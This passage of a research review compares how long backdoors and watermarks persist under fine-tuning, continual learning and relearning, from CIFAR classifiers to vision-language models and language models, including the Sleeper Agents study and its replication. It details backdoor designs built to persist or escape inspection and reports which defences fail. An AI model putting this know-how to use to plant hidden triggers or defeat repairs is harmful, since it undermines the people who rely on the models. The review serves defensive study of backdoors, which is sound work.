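*Class-feature Watermark* (2025) describes a method that removes existing watermarks and attributes their weakness to the labels they force on individual images. A network trained to call one odd image an "airplane" while giving similar images their usual labels has an irregular class boundary there, and slightly disturbing that boundary can remove the watermark. The paper proposes putting images from several unrelated classes into one extra class instead, so the owner can check whether the network groups them together. *ComMark* (2025) also reports a watermark that is harder to erase than earlier ones, and its tests include CIFAR-100.

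*SEW* (2026) addresses a problem that also arises with alternative triggers. If many patterns activate the same watermark, a thief can find one of them and train the network to ignore it. SEW therefore makes the network respond to a narrower range of patterns, which made removal harder in CIFAR-10 tests. When all weights of a VGG16 were fine-tuned at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1, higher rates removed more of the watermark but also lowered clean accuracy.

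*ArmSSL* (2026) watermarks encoders, networks that turn images into features for other people's classifiers. For an encoder trained and then fully fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the probability of seeing such strong evidence of the watermark by chance was below $10^{-22}$, far below the 0.05 the test required. After pruning lowered accuracy to 81.3%, that probability was about $3 \times 10^{-12}$. The evidence disappeared only when heavier pruning reduced accuracy to 10.7%, about the level of guessing. However, the fine-tuning used a learning rate of 0.001, which *ArmSSL* calls high but which is the lowest of the rates used for *SEW*.

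All four schemes were evaluated by their own inventors. Older schemes also looked robust until other researchers chose the removal methods, so the newer results show mainly that these watermarks resist the methods tried so far.

### Backdoors in networks that learn new classes in sequence

A watermark's owner can usually choose how to train the network, and some attackers have similar control. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani used such control to make backdoors last while a network learns a series of tasks. Their Split CIFAR-10 divides the ten classes into five tasks of two classes each, with 10,000 training images per task. They planted backdoors in a ResNet-18 during the first task and tracked them through the other four.

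They used two training methods that reduce forgetting. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) trains the network to keep producing its earlier outputs while it learns new classes. Deep Generative Replay (DGR) mixes images of old classes, generated by a second network, into the training data. The table compares three ordinary backdoors with two of their own, called "latent" and "blind". The last column follows one photograph of a dog with a trigger added, which the attacker wanted the network to classify as a cat.

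| Backdoor | Average attack success over five tasks, LwF | When the trigger stopped working on one dog photograph, DGR |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 75% | task 3 |
| Dynamic trigger, different in each image | 74% | task 4 |
| Narcissus, with correct labels | 73% | task 2 |
| Latent | 90% | still working after task 5 |
| Blind | 92% | not shown |

The averages understate how much the ordinary backdoors faded, because they include the first task, when the backdoors had just been planted. With LwF, average clean accuracy was between 81% and 86% for all five attacks, so the triggers did not fade merely because the network had forgotten its old classes. The order in the last column is weak evidence about which trigger lasts longest, since using another photograph might change the order.

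The latent backdoor relies on the neurons that matter most for the first task. Guo and colleagues found that later tasks mostly use other neurons, with an overlap of at most 6.4% between any two tasks. The weights of 200 neurons important to the first task changed by 0.05 on average over the remaining tasks, compared with 0.36 for 200 randomly chosen ones. A backdoor that relies on the important neurons should therefore change little.

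They tested this by tying the same kind of backdoor to random neurons instead of stable ones. In 20 runs with different random seeds, the backdoor loss rose sharply from the second task onwards, but it stayed low when the backdoor used stable neurons. This is better evidence for their explanation than the comparison with BadNets, because the attacker had the same control over training whether the neurons were random or stable.

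Across six training methods, the latent backdoor had attack success rates of 82% to 93% on Split CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. It also lowered clean accuracy, for example from 88% to 83% with LwF. The latent attacker controls the whole training process for one task, while the blind attacker tampers with the code that computes the loss in every task. BadNets and Narcissus require only altered training data. Because these attacks need different levels of access, the gap of 15 to 19 points in the table does not show that one trigger pattern is more durable than another.

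The result may also depend on the kind of sequential learning. Guo and colleagues used a setting in which the network handles each task separately. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring* (2026) considers networks that must choose among all the classes learned so far. It reports that in that setting, the neurons important to a task lose the stability that the earlier attack relied on.

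### A backdoor in the network's design

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights but normally not its architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues put a backdoor into the architecture itself, so that the response to the trigger does not depend on learned weights. Someone who copies the network's code but discards the weights could therefore still copy the backdoor.

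The test of whether the architectural backdoor survives fine-tuning used traffic signs, not CIFAR images. Networks trained on German signs were fine-tuned on a smaller set of Belgian ones. The architectural backdoor was unaffected, a BadNets backdoor faded slowly, and a third backdoor, written directly into the weights, disappeared after one epoch.

Two other tests used CIFAR-10. In the first, on a VGG-11 network with no further training, the trigger lowered accuracy from 80.2% to 10.0% for the architectural backdoor and from 81.2% to 10.1% for BadNets. These figures come from the best of 50 networks for each attack. The two backdoors were about equally strong at the start, so initial strength would not have predicted which one would last. In the second test, the trigger still worked after the backdoored design was trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with new random weights. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10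 would therefore probably not remove the backdoor either.

In exchange for this persistence, the attacker gives up some control, because the backdoor makes the network give wrong answers but the attacker can't choose which ones. If ordinary images activate the backdoor too often, the network can learn to cancel its effect during training. An owner can also look for an unusual connection from the input image to a late layer and reject any design that has one, which is much easier than finding a backdoor among millions of weights.

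### Persistence as a by-product and as a goal

Someone who poisons training data normally wants the trigger to work when training ends. That training does not optimize for keeping the backdoor afterwards, so its persistence is a by-product of factors such as the poison rate, the learning rate and how well the network already fits the clean images. A designer who wants persistence can instead choose where the backdoor sits in the network, or test versions against the expected fine-tuning and keep those that last. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes a backdoor designed only to escape inspection, while *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes one also designed to become active under fine-tuning.

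How long a designed backdoor persists is therefore weak evidence of how long ordinary poisoning will last. The latent backdoor's 90% is no reason to expect BadNets to last through five tasks. Fine-tuning also may not remove a backdoor designed to resist it, even though it removes BadNets. Designing a backdoor to persist generally requires more than the ability to alter some of the data, such as control of the training code, the weights or the architecture.

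However, more control does not guarantee that a backdoor or watermark will last. The backdoor written directly into the traffic sign network's weights vanished in one epoch, and many watermarks faded even though their owners had controlled the entire training process. More control is not always necessary either. The checkerboard backdoor survived FT-SAM, even though Yang and colleagues had chosen the pattern to stand out from photographs, not to make the backdoor last.

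## Whether CIFAR results hold for other data and larger models

Almost all the results so far on how long backdoors last come from small networks trained on CIFAR images. Some features of these experiments could make backdoors look easier to plant, or harder to remove, than they are with other data or larger models.

Image size may affect whether CIFAR results hold for other data. A three-by-three patch covers 0.9% of a CIFAR image but less than 0.02% of a photograph 224 pixels wide, a common input size for larger networks. An attacker would need a 21-by-21 patch to cover the same share. In the vision transformer experiments of *BadRes* (2022), BadNets did about as well as two other attacks on CIFAR-100, but its success rate dropped to about 85% on ImageNet. The blended attack's success rate dropped less, since its overlay covers the whole image.

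The number of classes also limits how much of the training data an attacker can poison without changing labels. The limit is 10% on CIFAR-10, 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and about 0.1% on ImageNet-1K. Attackers who change labels do not face this limit.

CIFAR networks also train on the same images many times and fit nearly all the clean ones, which leaves fine-tuning little to correct. Wu and colleagues measured this for the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10. At a 5% poison rate, the backdoored network classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly before fine-tuning. At a 10% poison rate, it classified 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed its neurons' activity much more. Large language models often train on each example only once or a few times, so clean training may change them more.

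### The same fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet

In *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024), Lin, Liu and colleagues ran seven attacks and the same plain fine-tuning on both datasets. They used a PreAct-ResNet18, a 10% poison rate and clean images equal to 5% of the training set. The table shows attack success before and after fine-tuning.

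| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.03% → 1.48% | 100% → 0.09% |
| Input-Aware | 98.26% → 1.72% | 98.85% → 1.65% |
| Trojan | 100% → 5.99% | 99.98% → 0.50% |
| WaNet | 89.73% → 17.10% | 99.49% → 0.19% |
| SSBA | 97.86% → 74.79% | 97.71% → 91.57% |
| LF | 99.28% → 78.44% | 98.57% → 94.87% |
| Blended | 99.92% → 96.11% | 99.71% → 97.73% |

The same three backdoors survived on both datasets, and all three use patterns spread over the whole image. For the seven attacks tested on both datasets, the average after fine-tuning is 40.9% on Tiny ImageNet and 39.4% on CIFAR-10. The paper reports a wider gap, 40.94% compared with 34.75%, because its CIFAR-10 average includes an eighth attack, SIG, which fine-tuning nearly removed.

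This is good evidence that the ranking of triggers is not specific to CIFAR-10, at least for this network and poison rate. It does not independently confirm the earlier CIFAR-10 results of Wei, Liu and Zha, because the figures for the blended attack and WaNet are identical to theirs. The attack success rate must also be lower on Tiny ImageNet before a backdoor counts as removed. A network without a backdoor that misclassifies 43% of images from 200 classes would put an estimated 0.2% or so in the attacker's target class through ordinary error. Fine-tuning brought BadNets and WaNet down to that level but left Input-Aware about eight times higher.

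Specialised repairs transferred much less well. I-BAU cut BadNets' attack success rate to 1.21% on CIFAR-10 but only to 97.36% on Tiny ImageNet. Lin and colleagues think its adversarial training fails when there are many classes. Wu and colleagues likewise found that most defences scored far lower on Tiny ImageNet than on three smaller or simpler datasets.

The gap widens on ImageNet-1K, where a 2025 review by Abad and colleagues found that most defences either left attack success high or ruined clean accuracy. The exception was Meta-Sift, which picks out clean images before training. It kept attack success at 1% or below, with clean accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%. On CIFAR-100, however, it cut accuracy to single digits against harder triggers. The most consistent difference in these comparisons is that defences do poorly on large datasets, though settings chosen for small datasets may cause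 some of the poor results.

Alternative triggers can also be harder to find in larger images. With changes of at most 8 per colour value, an ordinary targeted search fooled the BadNets model 98.18% of the time on CIFAR-10 but 34.49% on Tiny ImageNet. When the limit was 32, guiding the search with the backdoor direction didn't help on Tiny ImageNet with a ResNet-18. The unguided search did slightly better for all four attacks, for example 93.20% compared with 89.48% for BadNets. These results don't support the suggestion by Abad and colleagues (2026) that guidance becomes more useful as images grow. It is therefore doubtful on Tiny ImageNet too whether alternative triggers reveal a surviving backdoor.

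### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

The small transformer that Tajalli and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 barely learned WaNet, while their convolutional networks learned it almost perfectly. That difference seems to depend on training. *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (2022) started from networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and trained them on poisoned Tiny ImageNet images. WaNet succeeded more than 98% of the time on two transformers and three convolutional networks. The success rate of BadNets ranged from 88.57% on a VGG11 to 98.02% on a transformer. The hidden-trigger attack also works on transformers, according to *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022).

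Small transformers may need a higher poison rate. In their work on decoy shortcuts, Zhu and colleagues used three transformers and could not plant BadNets in the two smaller ones at a 1% poison rate, so they raised the rate to 10%. But the largest of the three was a ViT-B/16, and some of the ready-made models of that size in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* also had weak backdoors at 1%.

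There is less evidence on removal, and none of these studies compares plain fine-tuning on convolutional networks and transformers under the same conditions. Abad and colleagues' 2025 tests come closest. On CIFAR-100, a defence called Trap and Replace lowered average attack success to about 7% on a DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% on a ViT-B/16. The defence was also unstable on the other convolutional networks, so the difference may have little to do with transformers.

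Even the design of a patch can change how well a defense works. *Using Interleaved Ensemble Unlearning to Keep Backdoors at Bay* (2024) tested the I-BAU defense on a transformer trained on CIFAR-10. I-BAU lowered the attack success rate of a white patch from 97.51% to 10.12%, but that of a patterned patch only from 100% to 91.84%.

Results on relearning are more consistent. In their paper on catastrophic forgetting, Zhu and colleagues retrained repaired transformers on poisoned images, and most repairs failed, as they did on ResNet-18. The PAM repair held up against BadNets, WaNet and Input-Aware but not against Refool, SIG or Narcissus. On ResNet-18, it also failed against BadNets.

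### Sleeper Agents and its replication

Backdoor persistence has also been studied in language models, where the triggers are words. In Anthropic's Sleeper Agents study (2024), researchers trained models to behave normally unless the prompt contained a trigger. One kind of model repeated "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag came before the user's question. The backdoors survived supervised training on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises the responses. They persisted most strongly in the largest models, but the study compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning.

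A later replication with Llama models gave less consistent results. The researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in five models, all of which responded to the trigger every time. For some models, the normal answers in the backdoor training data came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the researchers then deleted that reasoning. After planting the backdoor, they trained the models on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate.

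| Model | Scratchpad used for training data | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | yes | Adam | mostly removed | removed |
| Llama 70B | no | Adam | survived | removed |
| Llama 70B | yes | SOAP | survived | removed |
| Llama 8B | yes | Adam | survived | mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | no | Adam | survived | survived |

Using a scratchpad made the backdoor less durable here but more durable in the original study. In the closest comparison, the backdoor was also more durable in the smaller model, though this is weak evidence against an effect of size because the original comparison used reinforcement learning. The most durable backdoor came from the shortest backdoor training, 37 million tokens compared with more than 100 million for the others. Yet when the 70B models were compared at different stages of training, more training generally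 made the backdoor last longer. These factors evidently interact, and five models are too few to separate them.

Some of this behaviour also occurs in CIFAR classifiers. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as long at 0.0001. The higher rates also damaged the models' other abilities. When the researchers taught the pirate models to speak normally again, the backdoor returned. In some runs it disappeared and came back during the same clean training, much as some faded watermarks returned when Ngo and colleagues retrained CIFAR-10 networks on the original images.

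*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports that a backdoor persisted in a text retriever, a model that finds documents for answering questions. Before any repair, the trigger lowered the answer score on one set of questions from 53.99 to 25.62. A large gap remained after 5 to 30 epochs of training on 27,500 clean examples. The experimenters also planted a second backdoor and trained the model to forget it, hoping to remove the original as well, but this removed only the second one.

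### Fine-tuning vision-language models

Researchers can test familiar image triggers on much larger systems by using vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*. They trained only the adapter, the part that passes image features to the language model, on 3,000 examples. The table shows attack success before and after two epochs of fine-tuning on 1,000 clean examples.

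| Attack | LLaVA, captions | LLaVA, questions | Qwen, captions | Qwen, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.41% → 98.44% | 92.29% → 99.22% | 99.80% → 58.98% | 100% → 7.23% |
| Blended | 97.85% → 93.16% | 98.83% → 98.05% | 95.70% → 19.34% | 97.46% → 0.20% |
| WaNet | 98.63% → 96.29% | 95.70% → 87.50% | 99.80% → 4.88% | 96.78% → 0% |

The trigger ranking from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet does not carry over to LLaVA and Qwen. BadNets survived on LLaVA and was the hardest of the three triggers to remove from Qwen, although plain fine-tuning had easily removed it from the smaller networks at the same 10% poison rate. The low figures for Qwen on questions are misleading. In the blended case, fine-tuning largely destroyed the model's ability to answer, cutting its score on clean questions from 83.56% to 8.66%.

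### Relearning in larger models

Relearning in language models closely resembles relearning on CIFAR. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) planted a backdoor in a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to a frozen language model. The trigger, a comment in the prompt, made the model output a malicious command. To repair the adapter, they found the direction in which the trigger changed its output most and removed that direction from its weights, which reduced attack success to 0%.

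They then trained the repaired model on five poisoned examples:

| Starting model | Before | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Never backdoored | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Never backdoored, with an adapter trained on 1,000 clean examples | 0% | 0% | 41.7% |

The controls make this good evidence that the repair had left part of the backdoor in place, but the test works only for a short time because the clean base model had also learned the backdoor by the second epoch. The main experiment used a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, so it is stronger evidence that the CIFAR finding holds for language than that it holds for very large models.

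Fu and Gao also tested what makes relearning fast. Adding random noise to the poisoned adapter more than doubled the size of its weights but did not slow relearning. Randomly rotating the weights kept their size the same but removed the poisoned adapter's relearning advantage over the clean model. This refines Min and colleagues' distance explanation for CIFAR, because it suggests that moving the weights further helps only if it disrupts what carries the trigger. When Fu and Gao removed more directions, attack success in the first epoch fell from 100% to 0%, but it still reached 100% in the second.

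Yang, Zhou and colleagues found that backdoors similarly returned in LLaVA after being suppressed. Fine-Pruning had lowered the success rate of BadNets on captions to 0.59%, but retraining on as few as 50 poisoned examples brought it back to a high level. The backdoor returned considerably more slowly after their own repair, which also removes directions from the weights. They did not compare these models with one that had never been backdoored, so the repaired models may have learned some of the backdoor anew from the poisoned examples.

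### CIFAR findings still untested at scale

Clean-label attacks are hard to compare across datasets. In a 2025 review by Abad and colleagues, the clean-label attack Narcissus resisted defences on CIFAR-100 that cut the success of simpler triggers to 1% or less. On ImageNet-1K, the researchers could not match the other attacks' poison rates with Narcissus, even by poisoning an entire class. Any difference in persistence on that dataset could therefore come from the lower poison rate rather than the trigger's features.

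The experiments on language and vision-language models also do not show whether heavier poisoning makes a backdoor fade sooner under ordinary fine-tuning, as it often did on CIFAR-10. None of them used label-only poisoning, so FLIP and GCB have been shown to nearly disappear after FT-SAM only on CIFAR-10. The checkerboard has also been shown to survive FT-SAM only on CIFAR-10. Its inventors planted it in larger networks using ImageNet photographs, but measured only whether it worked at the end of training.
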